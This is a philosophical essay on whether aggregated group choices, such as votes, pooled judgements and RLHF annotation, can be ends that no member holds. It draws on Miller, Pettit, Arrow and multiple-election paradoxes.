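# Can a Group's Aggregated Choice Be an End That None of Its Members Holds?

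## The question and the terms it uses

Groups settle many matters by rule. Electorates count votes, committees go by majorities, banks average one another's estimates, and companies that build AI systems pool the judgements of paid raters. Such a rule can produce a result that no one in the group wanted. Economists and political scientists have studied how often and why this happens, while philosophers have asked what it implies about groups. In particular, philosophers dispute whether a group can have an aim that none of its members holds. People usually suppose that when a firm or a nation is trying to achieve something, at least some of its members are trying to achieve it too.

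A club's three members, Ana, Ben and Chloe, plan their summer programme by voting one at a time on a lecture, a boat trip and a dinner. Ana votes for the lecture and the trip, Ben for the lecture and the dinner, and Chloe for the trip and the dinner. Each event passes by two votes to one, so the programme contains all three, although nobody proposed or voted for that programme. Brams, Zwicker and Kilgour (1998) analyse results of this kind in *The paradox of multiple elections*. The club example copies their smallest one, in which three voters fill three offices.

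Suppose the secretary now books the hall, the boat and the restaurant. It would sound true to say that the club is trying to hold three events this summer, but it is less clear what would make this true. Perhaps only the secretary is aiming at three events, because that is her job. Perhaps the members all wanted whatever the vote selected, and it selected these three. Perhaps the club itself has the aim, in addition to whatever its members think or want. Or perhaps nobody aims at the programme as a whole, and it is only the result of counting the votes.

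### End, intention, preference and output

An end is a state of affairs that an agent's actions aim at. For most purposes the word is interchangeable with "intention". Someone who catches a bus to get home intends to get home and has getting home as an end. Miller (2018), in *Joint Epistemic Action*, a philosophical study of voting and similar institutions, separates the two with the case of a poor marksman who fires at a distant clay pigeon. Hitting the pigeon is his end, because it is the point of the shot, but Miller holds that he does not intend to hit it, because he believes he will very probably miss. There can also be an intention without a further end, as when a person raises an arm for no reason. She does it intentionally, but the movement is not a means to anything, and for Miller an end always involves a means.

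Not everyone accepts that doubt rules out intention. In *Two Faces of Intention*, Bratman (1984) describes a skilled player of a difficult video game who doubts that he will hit the target, and Bratman sees nothing wrong so far with saying that the player intends to hit it. He separates trying from intending with a second case, in which the player plays two games at once, one with each hand. The player knows that the machines shut down if he is about to hit both targets, so he can hit either one but not both. Trying for each is sensible, since it raises his chance of hitting one. Intending to hit each would be irrational, because on Bratman's account a person's intentions have to fit together into a single plan that could succeed if his beliefs are true. The player is not irrational, so he does not have both intentions, and since the two games are alike, there is no reason to say he has just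 one. He therefore tries for each target without intending to hit either. A reader who disagrees with Miller about the marksman can therefore still distinguish ends from intentions.

The difference between ends and intentions matters for groups because having an end requires less than having an intention. A voter can have her candidate's victory as her end even if her party always loses the district and she expects it to lose again. If trying does not require the consistency that intending does, then a clash between two of a group's results is a stronger reason to doubt that the group intends both than to doubt that it aims at both.

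To prefer one thing to another is to rank it higher, and a person may do nothing about her ranking. A farmer, for example, can prefer rain to drought without aiming at rain. Bratman similarly distinguishes intentions from ordinary desires. He can, without irrationality, want to play basketball today and want to finish his paper today, even though he knows he cannot do both. He also observes that people sometimes settle on one of several equally attractive options, and so intend it without preferring it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009), an intention involves commitment and is not merely the strongest desire. Ballots and ratings collect preferences, or what people report as their preferences. The option that ranks highest when these are pooled is an end only if a person or group also aims at it.

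An output is the result that a rule returns, whether or not it is anyone's end. Miller's example is LIBOR, a benchmark interest rate for lending between banks. Leading banks each submitted an estimate of what they would have to pay to borrow from other banks, and the administrator dropped the outliers and averaged the rest to get a rate, say 3 per cent. When the system worked as it should, no bank was aiming at 3 per cent, and none could predict that figure, let alone bring it about. Regulators fined some banks billions of dollars for manipulating the rate. Unlike an honest bank, a bank that skewed its estimate to push the rate up or down had an end concerning the figure itself.

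### Three strengths of "no member holds it"

The claim that no member holds a result can mean that the result is nobody's first choice, that nobody chose it as a whole, or that everybody rejects it.

A result can be nobody's first choice and still be quite popular. Brams and colleagues give a case with three voters and four options. One voter ranks the options b, a, c, d, another c, a, b, d, and the last d, a, b, c. Everyone ranks option a second, and it beats each of the others by two votes to one in a head-to-head vote. It was on offer as a complete option, and most people would call it a decent compromise.

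The club's programme has weaker support than that, since nobody chose it as a whole. Long ballots produce such results almost automatically. In November 1990 Californians voted on 28 statewide propositions, and Brams and colleagues examined about 1.8 million ballots from Los Angeles County. No voter was on the county's winning side on all 28. They call this not very surprising, because 28 yes-or-no questions allow about 268 million combinations, far more than there were voters. The lack of a matching ballot is therefore poor evidence of what anyone thought about the winning package, which few people can have considered as a whole. Three environmental bond issues on the same ballot are a more interesting case, because they allow only eight combinations. The winning combination in the county was yes, no, yes. Fewer than 6 per cent of voters had chosen it, while 26 per cent had voted yes to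 all three and 25 per cent no to all three.

A group's aggregated choice can even be one that every member rejects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Shared Agency* illustrates this with a case like those the philosopher Philip Pettit uses. Three colleagues at an airport agree that they should take the train into the city only if it is safe enough, quick enough and scenic enough. One thinks it is unsafe, another thinks it is too slow, and the third thinks the view is too poor, but each is satisfied on the other two counts. Each therefore concludes that they should not take the train. Yet for each criterion, two of the three think the train meets it. If the group lets those majorities settle the conclusion, it takes the train even though every member concluded that it should not.

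Votes on the separate items do not show how strong the claim is in a given case. Ana, Ben and Chloe would cast the same ballots whether each of them did not mind the extra event or each thought that the club could afford two events at most and therefore rejected the programme.

If people vote as they think, a result that everybody rejects is also one that nobody chose as a whole or ranked first. But people sometimes vote against their own views. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Intentionality* gives the hypothetical example of politicians who vote to ban a form of abortion because their constituents press them to, although none of them personally believes that the law should forbid it. They chose the ban as a whole, yet none of them holds the view that an observer would ascribe to the group based on the vote. They may even have had the ban as an end, as a means of keeping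 their seats, so whether a member aims at a result is a separate question from whether she believes in it.

An argument about group ends can succeed for one of these strengths and fail for another. Someone who thinks that ends must belong to members can easily explain option a, because the voters may come to aim at it once they see that their favourites cannot win. That explanation fails for the train if all three colleagues still think that boarding it is a mistake, and a defender of this view would need to find some other end that they share, such as abiding by the procedure. Someone who hopes to show that a group can have an end which its members lack gets very little support from the 28 propositions, because an opponent can simply reply that the voters had no view of the whole. The train case is much harder to explain away if the colleagues have considered the question and answered no.

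### Aggregation rules, and their use in AI

All these results come from an aggregation rule, a function f that takes the preferences, votes or judgements x₁, …, xₙ of n people and returns one result, y = f(x₁, …, xₙ). The club's rule takes the majority on each event. A rule that counted votes for whole programmes would return a three-way tie between two-event programmes from the same three ballots, with no votes for the programme the club adopted. Miller identifies what he calls a joint mechanism by how it operates. If voters had backed Smith instead of Jones, he says, the mechanism would have been the same, but changing from first past the post to proportional counting would make it a different mechanism even if every ballot stayed the same. So the result depends on the rule as well as on the members, and anyone who credits the group with the result needs to explain why the output of this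 rule, rather than that of a rival rule, belongs to the group.

AI developers use such rules when they train models on human feedback. A large language model is a program that learns from a large amount of text to predict which words come next. After this initial training, it tends to reproduce whatever the text contained, including harmful material. Developers commonly correct this by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, annotators, usually paid workers, compare or rank several of the model's outputs by some criterion, such as harmfulness. Second, where more than one annotator has judged the same outputs, the developers pool the judgements, for instance by majority. Third, they use the pooled comparisons to fit a second model, the reward model, which can score any possible output on how well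 it meets the criterion. Fourth, they adjust the language model to produce high-scoring outputs more often. Some related methods, such as direct preference optimization, train on the comparisons without the last two steps.

A specification is a statement or training objective that sets out how an AI system should behave. It may be a written document, with rules such as when the system should decline a request, or the quantity that training is meant to raise. Developers can write the document themselves or base it on a public vote or the deliberations of a citizens' panel. If the public voted on it clause by clause, they could, like the club, end up with a text that nobody had proposed. Pooled annotation is more complicated than the club's case because annotators may never meet and may not think of themselves as a group.

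### The two answers

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on shared agency, Pettit holds that some groups have minds of their own and can reach and act on a conclusion that none of their members personally holds. Miller answers that a collective end consists of interdependent ends held by the members themselves. On this view, Ana, Ben and Chloe may share the end that whatever wins the vote should go ahead, while the programme of three events is only the output of the vote.

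## Collective ends and collective goods

### Miller's definition of a collective end

Suppose a team of detectives is working on a murder. The forensics officer is trying to find out whose blood is on the victim, and her colleagues have other jobs, but all of them are also trying to find out who the murderer is. For Miller, identifying the murderer is the team's collective end. His definition of a collective end has four conditions.

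Each participant must have the end as an individual. Helping is not enough, since Miller allows that one person can help another pursue an end without having that end or knowing about it. A courier who drives the blood sample to the laboratory may think he is delivering medicine.

A single state of affairs must also realise everyone's end. Two detectives in different cities who each want to solve a murder have similar ends, but an arrest in one city does not help solve the case in the other. Within the team, one discovery would achieve every detective's end.

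The ends must depend on one another too, so that each detective has the end only if the others do. Miller explains that none of them could identify the murderer alone, or only with difficulty, so it would make little sense for one to keep trying if the rest gave up. If a journalist and a cousin of the victim are both hunting for the killer, but each would carry on without the other, they do not have a collective end in this sense. Miller chooses the word "collective" because people also call an end "shared" when two people merely happen to be aiming at the same outcome. He does not require participants to be confident that the others will do their parts. They may only hope so, and may even believe that the others probably won't.

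Lastly, the participants must have a mutual true belief about all this. Each correctly believes that the others have the end, that the others believe this of her, and so on.

Some philosophers would require more. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Institutions* summarises Bratman's account, two people who paint a house together each intend that they both paint it, so the one who paints the walls also intends that the other paint the ceilings. Miller requires the painters to have beliefs about each other's work, but intentions only about their own. He also does without the special "we-intentions" that John Searle and others treat as basic.

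If Miller's definition is right, there cannot be a collective end that no member holds, because every participant has to hold it. But the definition is a poor argument against someone who believes in such ends, because she can agree that the detectives have a collective end in Miller's sense and deny that this is the only way for a group to have one.

Miller's definition does not require people to be aware of their collective ends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they can pursue one unconsciously, without ever having put it into words, and it can be implicit in their behaviour and attitudes. An end that people pursue over a long period can also be latent, meaning that nobody is pursuing it at the moment. For example, a lifeboat crew still has the end of rescuing people when all its members are asleep.

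Miller needs this flexibility, since few employees of a university or a police force regularly think about what the institution is for. But it fits awkwardly with the condition of mutual belief. If nobody has ever put the end into words, it is hard to see how everyone could believe that everyone else has it, unless those beliefs are implicit as well. A theorist might also credit people with an implicit end just because the theory needs them to have one. Anyone who ascribes such an end should be able to point to evidence of it in what people do.

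### Three meanings of a collective good

Readers can easily confuse a group's ends with things that are good for it, partly because writers mean different things by a "collective" good.

Economists are mostly interested in public goods, which are non-rival and non-excludable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* calls a good non-rival if one person's consumption leaves no less for others, and non-excludable if it is impossible to keep people from consuming it. If Bob pays for a street light, he cannot stop his neighbour Sally from benefiting from it, and her use of it leaves no less light for him. A grain of rice is both rival and excludable. Fish in the open sea are rival but non-excludable, while a film in a cinema is excludable but more or less non-rival. A good can also be public for some people and not for others. The economist Mancur Olson gave the example of a parade,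 which people in tall buildings along the route can watch for free while others have to buy tickets for the stands.

Whether a good is public in this sense does not depend on who provides it or what they intended. Marmor (2001) points out in *Do We Have a Right to Common Goods?* that a street light benefits everyone who might walk past it, regardless of who installed it and why.

Public goods tend to be under-supplied because people can enjoy them without paying. Suppose that a radio station would cost 150 and that Bob and Sally would each give up as much as 100 to have it. If they split the cost, each comes out 25 ahead. If only one of them pays, that person loses 50 and the other gains 100. If neither pays, there is no station and neither gains or loses. Each does better by not paying, whatever the other does. So if both are rational and self-interested, they will not get the station, although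 both would prefer splitting the cost to going without. Kallhoff (2014), in *Why Societies Need Public Goods*, lists Olson among the writers who connect public goods with market failures and severe shortfalls of collective action.

In this case both people would benefit from the station and want it, and both may know this about each other. Yet neither is doing anything to bring it about, so a benefit that everyone recognises need not be anyone's end.

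In another sense, a good is collective when people produce it together. Miller's example, in *Joint Political Rights and Obligations* (2015), is a crop of wheat that farm workers grow and harvest together. Producing something together can give the producers a joint right to it, which is a right that each of them has only along with the others. If three people write a book, each has a right to be named as an author jointly with the other two, and nobody else has that right. A collective good of this kind need not be a public good. The wheat is rival, since two people cannot eat the same loaf, and Miller notes that the grass on a shared pasture is rival as well. One person can also produce a public good alone, for example by putting up a street light.

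Miller (2009) holds that all social institutions exist to realise collective ends and to produce collective goods. But he does not equate the two, and in his paper on political rights he says only that some collective ends are also collective goods.

The philosopher Charles Taylor writes about irreducibly social goods, whose value can't be understood by looking only at what they do for each person separately. Keba (2010), in *Charles Taylor and the Possibility of Individualism about Identity*, explains that Taylor counts languages and cultures as such goods, but not national defence or fresh air, even though these may reach everyone at once. For Taylor, what a speaker says has meaning only against the background of the whole language, which is more than the sum of what people have said in it. He believes that a culture stands in the same relation to what people do, so anyone who values human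 agency has to value culture too. Hoipkemier (2018) reports Taylor's general idea that a common good in the strict sense is good "for us" and not simply for me and for you.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron makes a similar claim about goods like the conviviality of a party, which he says belong primarily to the group. Marmor answers that although conviviality is a property of the party, it is good for the guests and not for the party. Something can be good for me even if I can't enjoy it on my own. Marmor seems right about the party, and it is at least unclear why a language should be different.

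The outcome of this argument matters little for the question of group ends, though, because even if some goods are irreducibly social, it doesn't follow that any group has an irreducible aim. Taylor and his critics disagree about whether one can explain the value of a language by its value to individuals, not about whether its speakers, or some group made up of them, are trying to produce it. Keba stresses that Taylor is not a collectivist who thinks that societies are themselves persons.

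### Ends without goods and goods without ends

The wheat harvest is both an end and a good, since the workers are all trying to bring it in and it feeds people. Security is often both as well, although the people who aim at it and the people who benefit may not be the same. Police officers who work to keep a town safe also protect a visitor who has never thought about policing.

A gang's robbery can meet all of Miller's conditions without being a good. Suppose four people steal a painting from a gallery. Each wants the gang to have it, none would attempt the theft without the others, and all four know this. Even the gang may not benefit. If the painting turns out to be too famous to sell, and the robbers panic and burn it, they have still done what they set out to do that night, but nobody is better off. If they had found a buyer, it would still be strange to say that they had a joint right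 to the proceeds, as the farm workers may have to the crop.

There are also goods that nobody aims at. The best-known description of these is Adam Smith's invisible hand, in which people pursuing their own gain end up benefiting society. Marmor thinks that most of the goods people can only enjoy as a community, such as a culture, come about in something like this way. People behave as if they had a communal purpose, though typically nobody has one in mind. For example, the speakers of a common language were trying to buy bread, win arguments and get their children to bed, and over the centuries this produced a grammar and vocabulary that millions of people can use. Marmor makes an exception for goods like democracy and solidarity, which he thinks do require some collective action.

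Finally, some results are neither ends nor goods. Smoke that drifts from a factory over a town harms people whether or not they buy what the factory makes. Economists call such an effect on people outside a transaction an externality. The owners may know where the smoke will go without aiming to send it there, since they would be just as content if the wind carried it out to sea.

### How to tell an end from a good

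To find out whether something is a good, one looks for the people who benefit from it, but whether it is an end depends on its role in what people do. People who have an end choose actions with a view to it, count it as a failure if it does not come about, and try to put things right when it is going wrong. One would expect this if Miller is right that having an end always involves a means, because someone who does one thing to achieve another has a reason to do something else if the first stops working.

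The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on public goods mentions a honey producer whose bees pollinate the trees in a neighbouring orchard. Suppose a cooperative of beekeepers owns the hives. The bees produce honey and pollinate the fruit trees on the same flight, and both results are good for somebody. If the bees start visiting a clover field instead, the honey is as good as ever, but the orchard fails. If the beekeepers then leave the hives where they are, that is a sign they were aiming only at honey. If the orchard's owner starts paying them for pollination, they may well move the hives the next time this happens. Pollination would then have become one of their ends, although it is no more beneficial than before.

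A pattern of correction is evidence of an end only if it continues when rival explanations no longer apply. Without this condition, markets may seem to pass this test too easily. When bread runs short, its price rises and bakers bake more, so something appears to be correcting the shortage. But bakers can usually make more money by relieving a shortage, so the correction doesn't show that a sufficient supply of bread is an end of theirs or of the market. If they could make more by prolonging the shortage, and did so, they would clearly be aiming at profit.

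People can also have an end without actually correcting their actions to achieve it. Miller's poor marksman may have only one cartridge, so he cannot correct a miss, but he would still regard it as a miss. The members of the sleeping lifeboat crew are not guiding their actions by any end, though they would be if the alarm rang. In such cases the evidence is what people would do or would count as failure, which may be hard to establish.

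It can also be hard to establish whose end it is. Suppose the restaurant cancels the dinner in the club's summer programme and the secretary finds another restaurant. This shows that somebody is aiming at the dinner, but if Ana, Ben and Chloe do not care either way, it may just be the secretary doing her job. The case that the club is aiming at it would be stronger if the members complained that the club was not doing what it had decided to do, and told the secretary to fix it. Even then, someone could say that the members now have the end themselves.

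These points matter for aggregated outputs because people often defend them by their effects. Suppose the club's three events make all three members happier than any other programme would have. This would be a good reason to keep the voting rule, but it would not show that the club had been aiming at that programme, any more than the fruit shows that the beekeepers were aiming at pollination. LIBOR is a real example. Miller regards financial reference rates as a collective good because market participants rely on them, but the honest banks were not aiming at the figure that came out.

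Conversely, even if the three events were a disaster, the club could still have aimed at them, since groups can be wrong about what is good for them, just as individuals can.

Benefit can still be a clue to what people are aiming at, since they often aim at what is good for them. If a result serves everyone in a group, it is reasonable to check whether they were trying to get it. But they have to know about the benefit and be prepared to act on it. Bob and Sally know about the benefits of a radio station and still do nothing.

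### Functions that nobody has in mind

Someone might object that this makes purposes too dependent on what people have in mind. Sociologists such as Émile Durkheim and Talcott Parsons described institutions by their functions, meaning their contributions to society as a whole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on institutions notes that such explanations begin with the whole system and come to individuals only afterwards. University examinations, for instance, help employers find able and hard-working recruits. The lecturers who set them may never think about this, but it may be one reason universities continue to attract students and money. It sounds natural to say that this is part of what examinations are for. The objector could then argue that if an institution can have a purpose that none of its members has thought of, a group can have an end that none of its members holds.

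The problem with this argument is that a function is not an end. The encyclopedia's entry distinguishes the two and mentions two ways of understanding functions. Some philosophers understand functions in roughly causal terms. On a common version of this view, a thing's function is the effect that explains why it exists or persists. Animals have hearts because hearts circulate blood, but a heart is not trying to do anything. Others understand functions in terms of purposes, but they need not suppose that anyone has a corresponding mental state.

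The difference between a function and an end shows when something goes wrong. Suppose cheating becomes so common that employers can no longer learn anything from examination results. Employers lose interest in degrees, fewer people apply, and some universities close. The examinations no longer inform employers, which had helped to keep the universities going. Yet all this could happen without anyone regarding the loss of information as a failure or trying to reverse it. An institution that stops performing its function may just decline. If informing employers had been an end, someone would have had a reason to act against the cheating in order to keep employers informed.

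A function can become an end. If a university's governors learn what employers use examination results for and redesign the examinations to make them more informative, then the governors are aiming to inform employers. But the examinations may have had that function for a century before the governors took an interest in it.

Miller could also try to close the gap by saying that the members had the end implicitly all along. This will sometimes be true. If a librarian rearranges the shelves whenever students cannot find what they need, it is fair to say that she is aiming at something like spreading knowledge, even if she has never told herself so. We cannot say the same of a guard at the library who would be just as happy guarding an empty warehouse. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports the objection that many members of organisations do not have the institution's ends and may perform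 their roles only for the pay. How many members are like the librarian rather than the guard is an empirical question, and one cannot answer it by pointing to what the institution does for society.

One use of the word "function" does come close to what an end is. Some philosophers identify an intention by the role it plays in a person's thought and action, and call this role its function. According to the same encyclopedia entry, Bratman has extended this idea to institutions. His example is a company whose rules yield the result that it will supply medical goods to a certain customer. If this result is set to play the role that intentions typically play, Bratman counts it as an intention of the company. This is a much better candidate for a group's end than the usefulness of examinations to employers, because the result guides what people in the company do. Defenders of group agents, such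 as Pettit and his co-author Christian List, can agree with individualists such as Miller about that and still disagree about whether the end belongs to the company or to the people who carry it out.

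## How aggregation produces results that no member supports

Bratman's company acts on whatever its rules produce, and rules can produce results that nobody in the company supports. How far a result can differ from the members' views depends on the rule and the questions it is applied to.

### A winner that nobody ranks first

Dina, Eli and Faye are the trustees of a charity that can afford one of four projects, A, M, B and C. They rank the projects as follows.

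| | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dina | A | M | B | C |
| Eli | B | M | C | A |
| Faye | C | M | A | B |

Like option a in the example from Brams and colleagues, M is nobody's first choice but beats each of the others by two votes to one. This makes M a Condorcet winner, an option that wins all its pairwise contests. M also wins under the Borda count, which gives an option one point for every rival that a voter ranks below it. M gets two points from each trustee, or six in all, while A, B and C get four each.

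If each trustee simply votes for her or his favourite, however, M gets no votes and the other three projects tie. A run-off that starts by eliminating the project with the fewest first choices would drop M immediately. So the same rankings can make M the clear winner or the clear loser. (A reward model fitted to an equal number of comparisons of each pair would score M highest, as the Borda count does.)

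Now suppose M falls through. Dina and Faye prefer A to B, Dina and Eli prefer B to C, and Eli and Faye prefer C to A. Each trustee ranks the options consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle. Felsenthal (2010) lists this first among the best-known simple voting paradoxes and traces it to Condorcet's work of 1785.

Whichever project the trustees now choose, two of them would have preferred the same other project. The order of voting can also determine the result. If they vote on A against B and then the winner against C, they choose C. Starting with B against C leads to A, and starting with C against A leads to B. A chair who knew the rankings could get any of the three projects by choosing the order.

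The trustees' case proves that cycles are possible, but it is harder to say how often they occur in real life, because legislatures rarely vote on every pair of options. A well-known possible example is the Wilmot Proviso of 1846, a proposal to ban slavery in land acquired from Mexico, which the US House of Representatives considered attaching to a $2 million appropriation for negotiations. Using the political scientist William Riker's reconstruction of members' preferences, Brams and colleagues calculate that the House would have chosen the appropriation with the ban over the appropriation without it by 93 to 79, doing nothing over the appropriation with the ban by 107 to 65, and the appropriation without the ban over doing nothing by about three to one. But these preferences are inferred, since the House did not hold recorded votes on all three pairs, and Mackie, in *Democracy Defended*,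 disputes the historical cycles that Riker claimed to have found.

### Arrow's theorem

One might hope that a cleverer rule could always turn the members' rankings into a sensible ranking for the group. The economist Kenneth Arrow showed in 1951 that there are severe limits to this. Suppose that a finite group of two or more people ranks at least three options. The rule has to return a ranking of all of them, possibly with ties, and this ranking has to be transitive: if A is at least as high as B, and B at least as high as C, then A is at least as high as C. In its standard form, Arrow's theorem is that no such rule meets all four of these conditions:

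- **Unrestricted domain.** The rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- **Unanimity**, also called the Pareto condition. If everyone ranks one option above another, the group does too.
- **Independence of irrelevant alternatives.** The group's ranking of two options depends only on how the members rank those two against each other.
- **Non-dictatorship.** There is no member whose preference for one option over another always becomes the group's, whatever the others think.

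Majority voting on each pair meets the last three conditions, but the trustees' majorities form a cycle rather than a ranking. The Borda count always produces a ranking, but it violates independence. In the table above, A and B tie on four points. If Dina moves C above B while keeping A first, B drops to three points and A stays on four, so A is now ahead of B even though nobody has changed how they rank A against B.

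A short argument shows that the conditions clash if the rule also gives three voters equal weight and treats all the options alike. Independence means that when two options split the voters two to one, the group's ranking of them can depend only on that split. If the option with two votes always ranked higher, the trustees' rankings would produce a cycle, and if the option with one vote always ranked higher, they would produce the same cycle in reverse. So any two options that split the voters two to one must tie. Now suppose the voters' rankings are A, B, C; C, A, B; and A, C, B. A and C split the voters two to one, so they tie, and so do C and B. By transitivity, A and B tie as well. But all three voters rank A above B, so unanimity requires the group to do the same.

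Arrow's theorem is stronger than this because it assumes that no voter is a dictator, but not that voters have equal weight or that the rule treats options alike.

### A package that nobody chose

The trustees' cycle has the same structure as the club's summer programme. Their rankings can be restated as answers to three questions: is A better than B, is B better than C, and is C better than A? Dina answers yes, yes, no; Eli answers no, yes, yes; and Faye answers yes, no, yes. A majority answers yes to each question. Ana, Ben and Chloe cast these same three ballots on the club's events. But anyone could want all three events, whereas nobody with a consistent ranking could answer yes to all three of the trustees' questions.

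Brams and colleagues call it a "paradox of multiple elections" when the combination that wins item by item gets the fewest votes as a combination. They prove that every majority cycle produces one. The paradox can be more extreme than it was for the club. Suppose eleven people vote on four proposals. Eight vote for three proposals each, with two people leaving out each proposal, and the other three vote against everything. Every proposal passes six to five, even though nobody voted for all four and the most common ballot was a no to all of them.

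With only two proposals, the winning combination can rank third among the four possible combinations of votes, but it cannot rank last. This happened in 1993, when the House of Representatives passed both President Clinton's budget and the North American Free Trade Agreement. Only 18 per cent of members voted for both, while 36 per cent voted for the trade agreement alone and 32 per cent for the budget alone. Only Democrats voted for the budget, while three-quarters of Republicans and only 40 per cent of Democrats supported the trade agreement.

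Brams and colleagues had no complete ballots for presidential elections, so they treated each congressional district as a voter. In 1980 the Republicans won the presidency and the Senate while the Democrats kept the House. Of the 315 districts with a Senate race, 14.3 per cent produced that combination, making it the fourth most common of the eight possible combinations. In 1976 the Democrats won all three, which was also the most common combination, at 40.8 per cent of districts. These figures are only rough evidence about voters, because a district's result can hide many split ballots.

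An unpopular combination can win because voting item by item also rewards combinations that nearly match a ballot. With three yes-or-no items, it is equivalent to a scoring system in which each ballot gives three points to the combination it matches exactly, one point to each combination that differs on one item, minus one to each that differs on two, and minus three to its opposite. The club's full programme differs from each member's choice on one item, so it gets one point from each, for a total of three. Ana's programme of a lecture and a trip gets three points from her but loses one each from Ben and Chloe, for a total of one.

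This may make it look like a reasonable compromise, as M was for the trustees. But the scoring system gives every item equal weight, and the members may not. Suppose Ana dislikes the dinner more than she likes the lecture and the trip combined. Ben feels the same way about the trip, and Chloe about the lecture. Each member would then rather have no events than all three, but the vote still selects all three.

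This could not happen if each member cared equally about the three events and judged each one separately. The full programme matches more of the individual votes than any other programme, and a programme that suited everyone better would have to match even more.

A voter's view on one proposal may also depend on the result of another. Brams, Kilgour and Zwicker, in *How Should Voting on Related Propositions Be Conducted?*, imagine a voter who wants longer prison sentences and new prisons, but would rather keep sentences as they are if the prisons will not be built. How she should vote on sentences depends on the result of the prison vote, which she does not know yet. With two proposals there are 24 ways to rank the four possible outcomes, and only 8 of them avoid this problem. With three proposals, 384 out of 40,320 do, which is less than 1 per cent. These figures show how little a yes-or-no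 ballot can convey, but not how many real voters face the problem, because real voters are not equally likely to have each ranking.

The three environmental measures on the Los Angeles ballot, on forests, water and parks, together produced a combination that few people had voted for. Only the water measure failed, by 43.8 per cent to 42.2. Brams and colleagues also counted the votes by combination. If a voter skipped a question, they divided that vote equally among the combinations that fitted the rest of the ballot. On that count, the combination in which all three measures passed came first, and the one that actually resulted came fifth out of eight.

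They call the result a dubious compromise. But many people who wanted all three measures probably preferred two to none, so the result may have been more acceptable than it appears from this count.

Sometimes we can at least say that a majority would reject the package. Suppose that two people vote for all three proposals, and three others each vote for only one, a different one in each case. Every proposal passes by three votes to two, but the three others are each on the losing side twice. If they care equally about each proposal, they would rather reject everything than accept the package. Baharav, Constantinescu and Wattenhofer discuss this possibility, called Anscombe’s paradox after the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe, in *Condorcet Winners and Anscombe’s Paradox Under Weighted Binary Voting*.

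The winning combination of proposals may not even be close to what anyone voted for. *A strong paradox of multiple elections* (Scarsini, 1998) shows that all the combinations sufficiently similar to the winner can also receive no votes. For example, five people could each vote for three of five proposals so that each proposal gets three votes. All five would pass, although everyone had voted against two of them.

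### A conclusion that everybody rejects

The same ballots can lead to a conclusion that each member has considered and rejected. *Groups with Minds of Their Own* (Pettit, 2003) describes an employee-owned company whose workers are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to fund protection against electrocution. They agree that they should do so only if the danger is serious, the safety measure would be effective, and the loss of pay is bearable. Their views are as follows.

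| | Serious danger? | Effective measure? | Bearable loss? | Pay sacrifice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Employee 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Employee 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

The company could use a conclusion-based procedure, in which the employees each think through the three questions and then vote on the sacrifice. The sacrifice would be rejected by three votes to none. Or it could use a premise-based procedure, in which a chairperson takes a show of hands on each of the three questions and derives the decision from the majority answers. The sacrifice would then go ahead, as the train journey did for the three colleagues at the airport.

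Everyone can reject the conclusion in this way only if there are at least three premises. Any two majorities of the same group share at least one member, so if there are only two premises, somebody accepts both and therefore accepts the conclusion. Three majorities may have no member in common, as in the employees' case.

The idea comes from work by Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager on courts with several judges. In one of their cases, a defendant is liable only if there was a valid contract and his conduct breached it. One judge accepts that there was a contract but not that there was a breach, another accepts the breach but not the contract, and the third accepts both. A majority accepts each condition, but only the third judge would find the defendant liable. The defendant therefore wins if the judges vote on liability and loses if they vote on each issue separately. Legal scholars call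 this the doctrinal paradox.

A premise-based procedure can also block something that everyone supports. Kornhauser and Sager discuss an appeal in which either inadmissible evidence or a forced confession would be enough for a retrial. Suppose we add a third ground, such as a biased juror, and each of three judges accepts a different ground. All three believe there should be a retrial, but each ground fails by two votes to one, so there is no retrial if the court votes on the grounds.

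Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma. He argues that it need not be rare outside the courts, even though people often vote the same way for different reasons and never agree on a set of premises, because the premises can build up over time. *Aggregating Sets of Judgments* (List and Pettit 2002) gives the example of a political party that votes in January to cut taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to cut other spending. If the party also refuses to borrow, its earlier votes may commit it to cuts that most of its members oppose, even if they never agreed on their reasons for any of these decisions.

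A group in this position can avoid the unwanted conclusion by overturning one of the other majority judgements. The employees could keep their pay rise and declare, for example, that the safety measure would not work, even though two of them think it would. They must give up at least one majority judgement to be consistent, but logic does not determine which one. Pettit bases his view that some groups have minds of their own on how those groups keep their judgements consistent.

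### List and Pettit's theorem

List and Pettit prove that the dilemma arises under a much wider class of rules than majority voting. They consider a group of two or more people who judge at least two separate propositions, P and Q, along with "P and Q" and its negation. In the court case, P could be that there was a valid contract and Q that the defendant's conduct was a breach.

They assume that each member's judgements are complete, consistent and deductively closed. Complete judgements include either each proposition or its negation, and consistent ones never include both. Judgements are deductively closed if they include every proposition under consideration that follows from the ones accepted. List and Pettit then ask whether a rule can guarantee that the group's judgements will have these properties too, while meeting three conditions:

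- **Universal domain.** The rule works for any combination of judgements that the members could rationally hold.
- **Anonymity.** It makes no difference who holds which judgements, so nobody's views have special weight.
- **Systematicity.** The group's judgement on a proposition depends only on what the members think about that proposition, and it depends on this in the same way for every proposition.

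Their theorem is that no rule can do all of this.

Suppose one of three members accepts both P and Q, one accepts only P, and one accepts only Q. Two members then accept P, two accept Q, and two accept that P and Q are not both true. By anonymity and systematicity, only the number of supporters counts, so the group must accept all three propositions or none of them. If it accepts all three, it accepts P and Q but denies that both are true. If it accepts none, then by completeness it must accept "P and Q", because it has not accepted the negation. But P follows from "P and Q", and the group has not accepted P.

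This argument applies not only to majority rule but also to a rule that requires unanimity, or even one that favours the minority. For a larger odd number of people, we can add pairs in which one person accepts both P and Q and the other rejects both, so that the three propositions still have equal support. For an even number, we can suppose that half the members accept "P and Q" and half deny it. The group must then either accept both "P and Q" and its negation, which violates consistency, or accept neither, which violates completeness.

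The clash resembles the one in Arrow's theorem. In both cases, the rule settles each question without using people's views on the other questions, but the answers have to fit together.

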